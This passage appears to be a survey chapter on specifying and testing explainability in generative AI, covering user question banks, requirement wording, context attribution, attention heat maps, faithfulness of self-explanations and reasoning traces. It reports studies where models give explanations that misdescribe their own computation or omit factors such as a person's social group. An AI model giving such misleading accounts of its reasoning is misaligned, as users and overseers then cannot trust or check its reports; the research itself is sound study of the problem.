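Suppose a contract contains the sentence "The chatbot shall be explainable". One supplier adds a button that makes the language model write a paragraph of reasons. Another publishes a description of the training data, and a third links each sentence in the chatbot's answers to a web page. All three can claim compliance, and a tester cannot prove any of them wrong.

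*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four existing definitions of explanation and proposes its own, under which an explanation is information that helps a member of a target group understand some matter, in a given context and for a given goal. The sentence in the contract does not specify the group, matter, context or goal. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a requirement also state the explanation's form, level of detail and acceptance criteria. It warns that developers cannot validate a requirement that is too loose, but may be unable to meet one that is too tight. For example, they could not meet a demand for the reasons behind every word of a reply.

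### Collecting users' questions

An explanation answers a question, so designers can find out what explanations users need by collecting their questions. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) built the XAI Question Bank for this purpose in *Questioning the AI*. They listed the kinds of explanation that existing methods could produce, then worked out which questions each kind could answer. They also added questions about a system's data, output and performance, which brought the total to nine categories. A follow-up paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), matched each category to techniques that could answer it. The table applies their scheme to an invented loan refusal.

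| Category | What the applicant might ask | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the system assess people in general? | Its main rules or most important factors |
| Why | Why did it refuse me? | The facts that weighed most, or similar cases |
| Why not | Why did it not accept me? | The facts that stood in the way |
| How to be that | What would have to change for it to accept me? | The changes that would reverse the result |
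| How to still be this | What could change and still leave me refused? | The range of values that gives the same result |
| What if | What if I borrowed less? | The result for the changed application |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Accuracy figures, known weaknesses, the uncertainty of this result |
| Data | What did it learn from? | The source, size and coverage of the training data |
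| Output | What does the score mean? | A description of its scope and proper use |

Liao, Gruen and Miller tested the categories in interviews with 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM, who recalled 170 questions from users of their products. The categories covered 124 of the questions. The researchers set aside 22 others as specific to one product and sorted the remaining 24 into five new forms of question. This is good coverage for a list that started from the technology, but the practitioners were reporting their users' questions secondhand.

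In the follow-up project, a team building a system to predict events such as unplanned hospital admissions interviewed nine doctors and research nurses and collected 54 questions. After each question, the interviewers asked why the person wanted to know and what a good answer would look like. One participant asked which algorithm the system used and why the developers had chosen it. When asked why, she said she wanted to know what the model might miss, so that she could decide when to rely on her own experience instead. A short note on the model's weaknesses would help her more than a description of its architecture.

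The team then grouped and prioritised the questions, worked with the engineers to match them to techniques, and tested designs against what users had said they wanted. Liao and colleagues stress that their table of techniques is only a guide and that it covers systems that predict or recommend.

People ask different questions about generators. For *Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design*, Sun, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) held nine workshops with 43 software engineers, data scientists and researchers at a large technology company. Participants imagined themselves as Alex, a programmer whose team had just received an AI tool. Depending on the workshop, the tool translated code between programming languages, completed code or wrote it from a description in English. Participants saw real output from such tools, including a translation with a subtle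 bug, and wrote down what Alex would want to know.

Their questions fell into eleven categories, four of which the XAI Question Bank lacked:

- **Input:** what the tool accepts, and how specific a request must be to get good code.
- **Control:** whether users can set preferences, such as which software packages the code should use.
- **System requirements and impact:** what hardware the tool needs, how much energy it consumes and whether it may be used on confidential projects.
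- **Limitations:** which situations the tool does not cover.

Older research on software that adapts to its surroundings had already identified the first two, but the last two were new. Input was the most common category, with about 16% of all questions. The user of a generator writes the input and can spoil the result by writing it badly, whereas the input to a lending system is a fixed form.

"Why did it produce this?", the question that much XAI research addresses, was only the seventh most common. The scenario probably explains part of this, because Alex was new to the tool, and the IBM designers had also associated questions about data and output with first use. Sun and colleagues found that "why" questions tended to follow a surprising or suspicious result, and people who use a tool every day see more of those. Even so, a team that started from the available techniques would have built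 an answer to the "why" question and left the most common question unanswered.

No checklist covers every explanation need. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) applied the XAI Question Bank while people used an AI system and repeatedly found needs that the bank did not cover. Asking people directly also has a weakness, because people offered an explanation tend to say yes when the drawbacks do not occur to them. Obaidi and colleagues call this a "why-not mentality". In an earlier industrial study, Obaidi and others found that interviewers gathered more needs, and more varied ones, if they let people speak freely before showing them a list of categories. Asking people what they would do with the answer, as the hospital team did, helps to filter out requests for explanations they would not use.

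### What the answer is for

A designer of supply-chain software told Liao and colleagues that users needed to know why a delivery would be late because the reason determined what they did next. They could do nothing about the weather, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call. An explanation that listed the most influential variables without separating these cases would be accurate but wouldn't help users decide what to do. Other users wanted explanations to help them change how they worked with a system, correct its mistakes or judge whether it was good enough to adopt.

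In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) make the goal of an explanation an explicit setting. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews, then instructed a language model to explain a detector's verdicts using the cues those people had mentioned. Another 166 people compared these written explanations with a standard display that highlights influential words. The written explanations did better on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and decision support.

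Stating the goal in advance is useful, but persuasiveness and perceived trust are risky goals for a detector that can be wrong. For most purposes, the requirement should specify a task the user must do correctly, such as telling fake reviews from real ones.

### When the explanation should appear

In one of Leue and colleagues' examples, a man called Bob tries several times to order from a smart coffee machine, then gives up. Later his phone tells him that the machine was still being cleaned. The explanation is correct and easy to understand, but it comes too late to help him get a coffee. Explanations can also get in the way of people's work. One of the IBM designers said that doctors cared most about not having their workflow interrupted.

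An obvious time to offer an explanation is after a failure. In *ChatrEx*, Khurana, Alamzadeh and Chilana (2021) designed a spreadsheet chatbot that explains why it could not carry out a request. After an error message, the user can ask to see which parts of the request the chatbot recognised, where it got stuck and why. For example, it may have found several functions that fit "predicted trend", or it may lack the requested function and show the nearest alternatives. One version shows the explanation in the chat window, and the other highlights the relevant menus and columns in the spreadsheet.

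Fourteen people tried four chatbots: the two versions with explanations, one that only highlighted the words it had and had not understood, and one that offered web links without explanation. Thirteen reported that the chat-window version helped them recognise the reason for a failure, and 12 reported this for the spreadsheet version, compared with nine for highlighting and four for links. Nine reported that the chat-window version helped them know what to do next, compared with 11 for the spreadsheet version and four each for highlighting and links. Khurana and colleagues scripted the failures and did not ask anyone to complete the spreadsheet tasks, so the study does not show how many would have recovered. Their significance tests also treated the 56 ratings from 14 people as if they came from 56 different people.

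The design depends on the chatbot detecting its own failure. ChatrEx imitated systems that compare a request with a fixed list of intentions and give up if no match scores highly enough. A language model often fails by giving a fluent wrong answer, with no error message to trigger an explanation. A requirement for such a system needs to specify another trigger, such as a user's question or a type of answer that always carries an explanation.

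Showing every explanation all the time is a poor substitute for a testable requirement. In *Design Features for Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI) Systems in Knowledge-Intensive Service Work*, Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a customer-support assistant they built with seven explanatory features. It gave sources, coloured phrases by importance, showed similar cases, suggested further prompts, pointed out missing information that would change the answer, displayed a confidence score and described its steps. They drew the features from theories of human reasoning and 107 experimental studies, and held workshops with 13 and then 12 customer-service experts. The prototype used GPT-4 and 191 entries from a mobile phone company's public help pages and forum.

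Eight experienced users of generative AI then thought aloud while they tried the system. They valued links they could click to check an answer but complained of too much text. Some wanted "explanations for the explanations". They found the similar cases cluttered and the suggested prompts too close to the original question. The system calculated its confidence score from text similarity in its search step. The score always seemed high, and some participants suggested showing it only when it was low. Participants became more confident when alternative answers agreed, although a model can repeat the same mistake across answers.

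None of the eight participants was a support agent, and Reinhard and colleagues did not measure whether any feature helped people catch errors. The study is good evidence that seven explanations at once are too many, but it cannot show which ones to keep. Participants asked for buttons to bring up each feature, so an explanation would at least appear when somebody wants it.

### Desirable qualities that conflict

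Once a team knows the user, the question, the purpose and the moment, it has to decide what a good answer would be like. Schneider lists eight qualities that are new or newly important for generative AI:

- **Verifiability:** the explanation helps the user to check the output, ideally without much effort.
- **Lineage:** a record shows which data, models and companies contributed to the result.
- **Interactivity and personalisation:** users can ask for the explanation they need.
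- **Dynamic explanations:** the system chooses what to explain in each case, such as the most surprising feature of a text.
- **Cost:** the benefit justifies the expense, including the risk of giving something valuable away.
- **Alignment criteria:** the explanation is helpful, honest and harmless, like the output itself.
- **Security:** the explanation does not help attackers or reveal secrets.
- **Uncertainty:** the user learns how confident the system is.

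An older ideal held that an explanation should include every relevant factor. A generated image contains millions of bits, which makes that impossible, so the requirement must specify whether the requirement's author, the user or the system chooses what to explain.

Openness conflicts with security when the user gains by exploiting the answer. In one study that Schneider describes, people negotiated prices with a language model, asked it what criteria it used, which a human negotiator might have kept secret, and used its replies to get better deals. Competitors can also copy a model by training their own on its output. Researchers trained a model called Alpaca on text from one of OpenAI's models. Written-out reasoning makes such text more useful for this kind of training. A dynamic explanation can also conflict with honesty, because Schneider allows the system to choose whatever content will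 satisfy the reader.

A team can often resolve these conflicts for a particular user asking a particular question, but no single level of openness resolves them for a whole product. For example, a shop's sales assistant can refuse to tell a customer its lowest acceptable price but disclose it to the shop's auditor.

### Wording the requirement

Obaidi and colleagues drew up a guideline for writing requirements from eight core publications, interviews with three developers and a survey of 20 practitioners. It asks for requirements that are unambiguous, clear, understandable, verifiable, readable, structured, singular, objective, complete and precise in their terms. Writers who follow it avoid words such as "appropriate" and "intuitive", put one demand in each requirement and state the actor, the trigger, what the system does and the expected outcome. The guideline leaves out correctness, which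 the practitioners rated highly, because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a requirement reflects what users need.

The researchers built the guideline into a tool that drafts requirements with a language model. Six practitioners wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool, and their average time fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since they all used the tool second. Eighteen developers saw no significant difference in quality between the two sets of requirements. The practitioners had the guideline in both rounds, so the experiment cannot show whether the guideline itself improves requirements.

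One of the tool's failed drafts required explanations to make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand", but did not specify which parts were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how to check the result. Another required correct juice quantities in a shopping list, but the user had found a bug and needed a repair more than an explanation.

Leue and colleagues list nine general requirements for the system. It must be able to produce explanations that users understand, with suitable presentation and content, and it should be able to adapt their timing and scope. It needs models of the user, the situation and itself from which to derive the explanations. The explanations must also be correct and measurably improve understanding. They illustrate the list with two invented traffic scenarios and do not claim that it is complete.

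Leue and colleagues set a strict standard of correctness, requiring that developers be able to deduce each explanation from provably correct models of the system and its context. A program that follows written rules can come close to meeting this standard, but nobody has such a model of how a large language model reaches an answer. Leue and colleagues also make correctness part of the definition of an explanation, so a false explanation would not count as an explanation at all. Testers need to be able to say that a chatbot gave a false explanation, so it is more practical to make correctness a separate requirement, as NIST's principles do.

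Tests of a generative system also have to allow for its randomness, since one good reply is weak evidence that it works reliably. *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes pass@k, a common measure for code generators that counts a success if any of *k* attempts works. This suits a programmer who can run all the attempts and keep the best, but it would overstate how well a chatbot works for users who see only one reply and cannot test it.

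### A worked example: the benefits office

The following case and its numbers are invented. An office uses a program to decide claims for housing support. The program applies published rules and logs the rule and facts behind each decision. A chatbot built on a language model answers claimants' questions. The original requirement was that the chatbot "shall be explainable".

In interviews, claimants asked why the office had turned them down, what would have to change and whether the office had the right information about them. Caseworkers who handle appeals asked what information the program had and what messages the chatbot had sent the claimant. The office replaced its one sentence with five requirements.

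| User | Trigger | What the chatbot must do | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused claimant | Asks why the claim failed | Name the rule and the recorded fact that decided it, and give no other reason | Testers compare replies on 300 test claims with the log | No wrong replies |
| Refused claimant | Asks what would change the result | State a change in one fact that would make the claim succeed | Testers enter the change into the rules program for 100 claims that one change could reverse | At least 98 claims succeed |
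| Refused claimant | Receives the reason | Show where the recorded fact came from, and its date | 60 volunteers check two refusals against a fictional claimant's papers; one refusal rests on a wrong record | At least 48 reject the wrong record and accept the right one |
| Any claimant | Asks something that neither the rules nor the file can answer | Say what information is missing, without guessing | Testers ask 100 such questions | At least 97 correct replies |
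| Caseworker | Opens an appeal | Show the version of the rule, the facts used and the exact message sent | Caseworkers new to the case reconstruct 40 decisions | At least 38 within ten minutes |

The office set the thresholds according to the harm an error would do. A false reason for a refusal could lead someone to drop a valid appeal, so the first requirement tolerates no errors in the test. That does not prove that the chatbot never makes one. If it gave a false reason in 1% of cases, the chance of 300 correct replies in a row would be

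$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

A pass is therefore good evidence that the true error rate is below 1%, if the test claims and the wording of the questions resemble real ones. Testers would also ask the same question about some claims several times to see whether the reason changes between replies.

The third requirement tests whether the explanation helps people judge a decision. Volunteers fail if they believe everything or doubt everything. The requirements also limit one another, because a chatbot that declined every question would pass the fourth but fail the first two.

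The rules are public, so the chatbot can tell a claimant which change would reverse the result without revealing a secret. It does not tell claimants which patterns trigger a fraud check, but the office's auditor can see those patterns, and a data protection authority could still demand them.

The first requirement is testable only because the rules program logs the reason for each decision. If the language model decided claims itself, the testers would need another way to find out what caused each decision.

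## Explaining an output after it has been produced

To find out what caused a language model's output, people have to investigate afterwards by changing the input, reading numbers from inside the model or asking the model itself. Kumarage and Saarela's *Explainability in Generative AI* examined nine review articles and found that they discussed post-hoc methods like these more than any others. Most of the methods come from work on classifiers, which assign an input to a category, and they fit generated text and images less well.

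### Removing parts of the prompt

The simplest form of input attribution removes one part of the prompt and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. Suppose a chatbot gives the response $R$ to a question $Q$ using a context $C$, which consists of several retrieved passages. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of passage $s_i$ as

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

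The first term is the log-probability of the response given the whole context, and the second is its log-probability given the context without the passage. The method feeds the same response back into the model and multiplies the probabilities the model gives to each of the response's tokens (words or word fragments). This requires access to those probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

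In a hypothetical example, a patient asks a chatbot how to take a tablet. The chatbot has three passages to draw on and answers "With food".

| Passage removed | Probability of "With food" | Score of that passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | |
| The manufacturer's leaflet | 0.15 | log(0.60 / 0.15) = 1.39 |
| A pharmacy's opening hours | 0.60 | log(0.60 / 0.60) = 0 |
| A forum post that advises an empty stomach | 0.75 | log(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22 |

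The leaflet made the answer four times as likely. The forum post has a negative score because it made the answer less likely.

Deleting words can leave a prompt that nobody would write, and the model's response to it is a poor guide to its normal behaviour. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, for whom a model listed golf, hiking and cooking as interests. Deleting "Palm" would place Dave in a city that does not exist. They recommend replacing a detail with a natural alternative, such as another city. Because removing one detail at a time can miss joint effects, they also used Shapley values, which average each detail's effect over many combinations of the others. The city increased the likelihood of golf the most (1.08), followed by Dave's occupation (0.76). His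 name made golf more likely (0.47) and cooking less likely (−0.45), which suggests that the model associates hobbies with gender.

These scores depend on the alternatives used for comparison. Palm Coast might matter a lot compared with Seattle but very little compared with another Florida resort.

Computation is another difficulty, since a context of 500 sentences needs 501 runs of the model. Liu and colleagues reduced it by reusing calculations for the unchanged beginning of the prompt, scoring whole paragraphs before sentences in the best ones, and using a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. In some cases, these shortcuts together made the method more than 300 times faster. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of runs can depend only on the accuracy required, whatever the prompt's length.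 Their proof assumes that the joint effects of suppressing many parts of the prompt fade quickly enough. They tested their method on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. The method works by partly switching off pieces of the prompt inside the model, so an outsider cannot apply it to a closed service.

### Why long answers are harder to attribute

A classifier produces one label with one probability, but a reply of 100 tokens is a chain of 100 predictions. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, reduce the chain to a single number by averaging:

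$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, which may have been altered, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the original reply, $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it, and $\ell$ is the length of the reply in tokens. A passage's score is how much $S$ falls when the method removes that passage from the input.

Averaging the change in log-probability over a whole reply can understate the effect of an input on the most important token. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, and removing a medical guideline lowers the log-probability of the dose by 3 but leaves the other 99 tokens unchanged. The guideline then scores 0.03. An instruction to be friendly that raises every token's log-probability by 0.05 would score higher, although the patient cares about the dose. It is therefore better to choose one statement in the reply first and explain only that statement.

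If a service returns only text, the tester has to request a new answer to each altered prompt and measure how similar it is to the original answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several measures of similarity and found that some gave scores close to those based on probabilities. But a general measure of similarity may rate "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" as nearly the same. Answers also vary at random, so the tester has to repeat each request or turn the randomness off to tell whether removing a passage changed the answer.

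Generated text is also harder to explain because each token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words "Le chien est" make an adjective likely to come next, and the English word "black" determines which adjective it is. The same attribution method identifies the French words as the main influence on "noir" if it can score them, and "black" if it can score only the prompt.

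Nguyen ran such a method on a model's answers to 120 factual questions. When every token could receive a score, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total and the question received 25%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such a result that the prompt mattered little. For example, an engineer investigating a false statement in a summary might see high scores on the summary's earlier words and rule out the source document as the cause. The engineer would then adjust how the model generates text, even though the cause could be a misleading sentence in the document. To test the document, the engineer should hold the summary's earlier words fixed and score only the document.

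### When a source matters but scores near zero

Suppose the patient's chatbot had retrieved two copies of the leaflet. Removing either copy might reduce the probability of "With food" only from 0.60 to 0.58, because the other copy would still support that answer. Each copy would score only 0.03, even though removing both would reduce the probability to 0.15.

This happens often enough to make removal a weak test of where a statement came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) measured how well removal scores identify the origin of claims made by six models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and removing the whole context scored between 0.62 and 0.75. ContextCite, a well-known method, removes random combinations of passages and fits a weighted sum to the results. With 64 combinations per claim, it scored 0.51 on one of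 the models, slightly below removing one passage at a time.

A model can also make up for a missing passage from memory. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares how four attribution methods ranked passages before and after models were trained further on a set of documents. On Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. A passage can therefore score lower because the model has learned the same fact in training, even though the passage supports the answer as well as before.

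Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, but whether they are depends on what the user wants to know. If an engineer wants to know whether the answer would have been different without the passage, a score near zero is correct. The score is misleading when an interface presents it as a sign that the source is irrelevant, because a patient who wants to check the advice needs the leaflet even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

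### Heat maps for generated images

Text-to-image systems convert the user's description into numbers and use them to guide the diffusion model, as Schneider explains. Many do this through cross-attention, a calculation in which each position in the unfinished image draws on the words of the prompt in different proportions. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) gives the formula for one denoising step:

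$$A_t = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$Q$ holds a list of $d$ numbers for each image position, and $K$ holds one for each word. Their product measures how well each position matches each word, and the softmax function turns the matches into shares that add up to 1 for each position. For example, if one position's scaled matches with "cat", "on" and "sofa" are 2, 0 and 1, the shares are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so that position draws mostly on "cat".

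*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) turns these shares into an explanation for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Its method, DAAM, collects the shares for one word at every position, enlarges the resulting grids to the size of the picture and combines them across the network's layers and all the denoising steps. This produces a heat map for each word, so the user can click on "cat" and see the region that drew on it most. The software must record the shares while the model generates the picture, or generate the same picture again to obtain them.

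Tang and colleagues tested the maps for nouns by using them to outline objects, and asked people to rate the maps for all kinds of words. They also used DAAM to study faults in the generator and found, for example, that adjectives affect too much of the picture, so a colour meant for one object can spread to the background. A user who sees this in a map has a reason to reword the prompt.

Combining all the maps into one discards information. According to *D-Fusion* (2025), maps from the early steps do not locate objects accurately because the layout has not yet formed, and maps from the late steps concentrate on details such as a cat's face. Maps for words that do not name objects have no obvious meaning. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) proposes combining only the parts of the attention calculation that respond most to the concept.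 Some newer generators process the words and the image together. For these, *ConceptAttention* (2025) describes a method that yields sharper maps than ordinary cross-attention.

A heat map shows where the model used a word, but not how the picture would have differed without it. If the map for "bright" covers a snowy landscape, the word may have produced the snow or only lightened it. To find out, an engineer has to remove the word and generate the picture again from the same initial noise.

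### Asking the model why

To produce a self-explanation, the chatbot adds the user's "why?" to the conversation and the model continues the text, as it does for any other message. The model can use some results of its earlier calculations as it writes, but ordinary training does not teach it to report them. During training, it learns from many explanations written by people, and from the scores of raters who usually cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's internal calculations.

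Researchers can test a model's explanation of its own output by checking whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), Madsen, Chandar and Reddy asked models to edit a text so that their own classification of it would change, for example from a positive review to a negative one. They then gave the edited text to the same model in a new conversation. If the classification stayed the same, the model had described its behaviour wrongly. They also asked models to list the most important words, or to black out the words they needed to classify the text. The most reliable kind of explanation differed between models and tasks, so a good result for one product is little evidence about another.

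Counterfactual simulatability is a broader test of whether a reader can use an explanation to predict the model's answer to a changed input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues introduced it in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). In their example, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model would also answer that penguins can fly. If it answers that they cannot, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about eagles was correct. Chen and colleagues found that explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led to wrong predictions, and that more plausible explanations did not lead to better predictions.

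More recent results are better. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, on 7,000 changed inputs about health, business and ethics. They measured how much of the possible improvement in prediction an explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

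The two values of $a$ are the accuracy of predictions with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.30, or 20%. The models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were badly misleading.

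These results show that self-explanations are informative, but they provide less than half of the possible improvement. A user who sees a single explanation also cannot tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

Averages can also hide the most important omissions. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues changed the facts in a question one at a time, then compared the facts that changed the answer with those the explanation presented as important. In some cases, a person's social group influenced the answer but the explanation didn't mention it.

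### The addition example

A self-explanation can predict a model's answers well and still misdescribe how the model reached them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a replacement for parts of the network from "features", units that each tend to respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

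The model used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was in the low nineties. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. This is a sound justification, because anyone who follows those steps gets 95, but it is false as a process explanation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its own way of adding because that helped it predict the right numbers. Nothing in its training required its explanation to match the method it used.

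A test of counterfactual simulatability would not detect this mismatch. A reader who believed that the model carries the 1 would correctly predict that it answers 96 to 37 + 59. Successful prediction may be enough for a customer who wants to know how a chatbot will treat the next case, but it isn't enough for a researcher looking for a hidden fault, because two methods that agree on ordinary inputs may differ on unusual ones.

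### Training models to explain themselves accurately

Researchers can change training so that it rewards accurate self-explanation. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. The researchers first trained the models to make choices, for example between flats, using randomly generated preferences, such as how much weight to give natural light relative to quiet surroundings. This meant they knew the correct explanation in advance. The models could report these weights with some accuracy, although the training examples showed only the choices. Further training on correct reports made the models' reports more accurate, including about preferences that the researchers had not trained into them.

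In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues used existing methods to find out what a model's features represent, how changes to its internal activity affect the output and which input words influence an answer. They then trained models to describe these findings in words. With tens of thousands of examples, the models learned to answer new questions of the same kinds. A model generally explained itself better than a different model could explain it, even when the other model was more capable.

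In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model when its written reasoning lets a second model predict its answers to changed inputs. This training raised the second model's accuracy by 35 percentage points in tests of whether a planted hint had swayed the first model, but by only 2 points on more general changes to the input.

Models thus seem able to learn to describe themselves accurately, at least for questions similar to those in their training. However, their accuracy is limited by the quality of the explanations they are trained on. A model that learns from removal scores will also learn to call a passage unimportant whenever a second copy of it was available. For most open-ended answers, nobody has a correct explanation to train on.

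### Explaining another model in conversation

Conversational XAI avoids part of this problem by using separate software to produce the explanation. The chatbot works out what the user is asking, chooses an explanation method, runs it on the model being explained and puts the result into words.

TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues presented in 2023, explains classifiers such as one that predicts diabetes. A language model translates the user's question into a command in a small formal language. For example, "What matters most for patients over 50?" becomes a command to select those patients and calculate the importance of each factor. A separate program runs the command and inserts the results into prepared sentences. When several methods could supply the importance scores, the program changes the inputs and chooses the method whose scores best match how the classifier's predictions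 change.

In *XAgent*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert gave a language model a larger role. Their system explains a random forest that rates loan applicants as good or bad risks. The table shows how the system handles an invented question, "Why is this applicant a bad risk?"

| Step | What XAgent does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the question | A neural network matches it to the most similar entry in a bank of reference questions | It selects a similar question with a different meaning, such as how the system rates people in general |
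| Choose a method | A fixed list assigns an explanation method to each reference question | The method answers something slightly different from what the user wanted to know |
| Run the method | The method analyses the random forest and returns a table, graph or number | The result is only an estimate, and another method may give a different one |
| Phrase the result | The system fills in a template, and the language model Llama-2 rewrites it | The new wording changes a number, drops a condition or overstates the result |

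XAgent reduces errors in the first step by offering the five closest reference questions when it finds no good match. In the last step, it instructs Llama-2 to reword the result without adding or omitting information, but the user receives the new text unchecked. Llama-2 may not follow the instruction, so a more cautious system would compare the numbers in the two versions or show the original result beside the new wording. Llama-2 answers questions about terminology from memory, without using the explanation methods. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it may make up information, and write that they prefer an inaccurate answer to none.

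He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, let GPT-4 choose the explanation method as well. It had five tools for explaining a loan decision, including one that scored the importance of each fact and another that found the smallest change that would reverse the result. Users could phrase their questions freely, but a mistake by GPT-4 could now affect how a question was parsed, which method was chosen and how the answer was worded. Smooth wording can also hide an error in any earlier step, and He and colleagues found that the GPT-4 version made overreliance worse.

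Conversation also lets users question an explanation. *Tell me more* (Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes follow-ups that complement an explanation, replace it or validate it. A loan applicant who is told which change would secure the loan could validate that explanation by asking about similar applicants or about the result of a second method. Agreement between the two methods is reassuring only if they do not share a weakness.

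The separate software helps most with what-if questions. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary clinic that decides which patients with chest pain need to see a heart specialist the same day. Its rule gives 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a protein that indicates heart damage) and 0.5 for being over 65, and subtracts 1 if there is a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Patients with at least 2 points go to the specialist. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace and raised troponin has 2.5 points, but would have 1.5 if the troponin were normal, which is too few to be sent to the specialist.

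The clinic later asks a chatbot the same question about one of the chatbot's own decisions. The chatbot replies that this depends on the overall picture and that it would still lean towards the specialist. Nobody can tell from this reply what it would recommend if it were given the case with the changed value. A conversational XAI system would enter that value into the model and report the new result. A chatbot that makes its own recommendations could do something similar by running the altered case several times in fresh conversations and counting how often each answer comes up.

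### The objection to simplified stand-ins

Many of these methods explain a large model through a simpler substitute. ContextCite uses a weighted sum, and Anthropic uses a network of features with names such as "ends in 6". Pafla and colleagues object that people supply the concepts in such a substitute and may then mistake them for the model's own. Their main example is Anthropic's research, in which the researchers grouped features by hand and labeled each group to make the diagrams readable.

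The method reportedly produces readable diagrams for only about 35% of prompts, works poorly on long ones and leaves some of the model's computation unexplained. It also takes a lot of expert work, so a nurse could not use it to question a recommendation during a shift.

The objection also applies to the addition example, since "estimates the rough size" and "works out the last digit" are human descriptions of patterns in numbers. But researchers can test a description by intervening in the original model. In the same study, Claude had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the diagram showed features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity of those features with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". People chose the label "Texas", but the changed answer came from the model, so it is evidence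 that the label fits. The label may still be incomplete, because the same features may also respond to things that nobody has examined.

Pafla and colleagues accept that simplified models are useful for analysis and debugging. An engineer needs a simplified model only to suggest where a fault might be, and can then change the real model or its input to see whether the fault disappears. A wrong suggestion wastes only some of the engineer's time. But a patient who takes the same simplified model as the reason for a treatment cannot test it this way.

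## Showing the model's reasoning before the answer

A model writes a self-explanation after its answer, so the explanation cannot have influenced that answer. Reasoning models, by contrast, generate text before they answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes how they use this internal reasoning to plan, compare alternatives and recover from ambiguity. Researchers call the text a reasoning trace or chain of thought (CoT).

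### How the trace enters the answer

Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores its final answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to high scores. The trace tends to contain useful steps because writing them out helps the model reach correct answers. But when the program scores only the answer, the model can score well with a trace that is incomplete or even unreadable.

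Asked whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo, a reasoning model might list the years for each city, count three and two, and then answer yes. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the trace and $y$ the answer, the probability of the whole output is

$$p(z, y \mid x) = p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The model first writes the trace from the question. It then writes the answer with both the question and the trace in its input.

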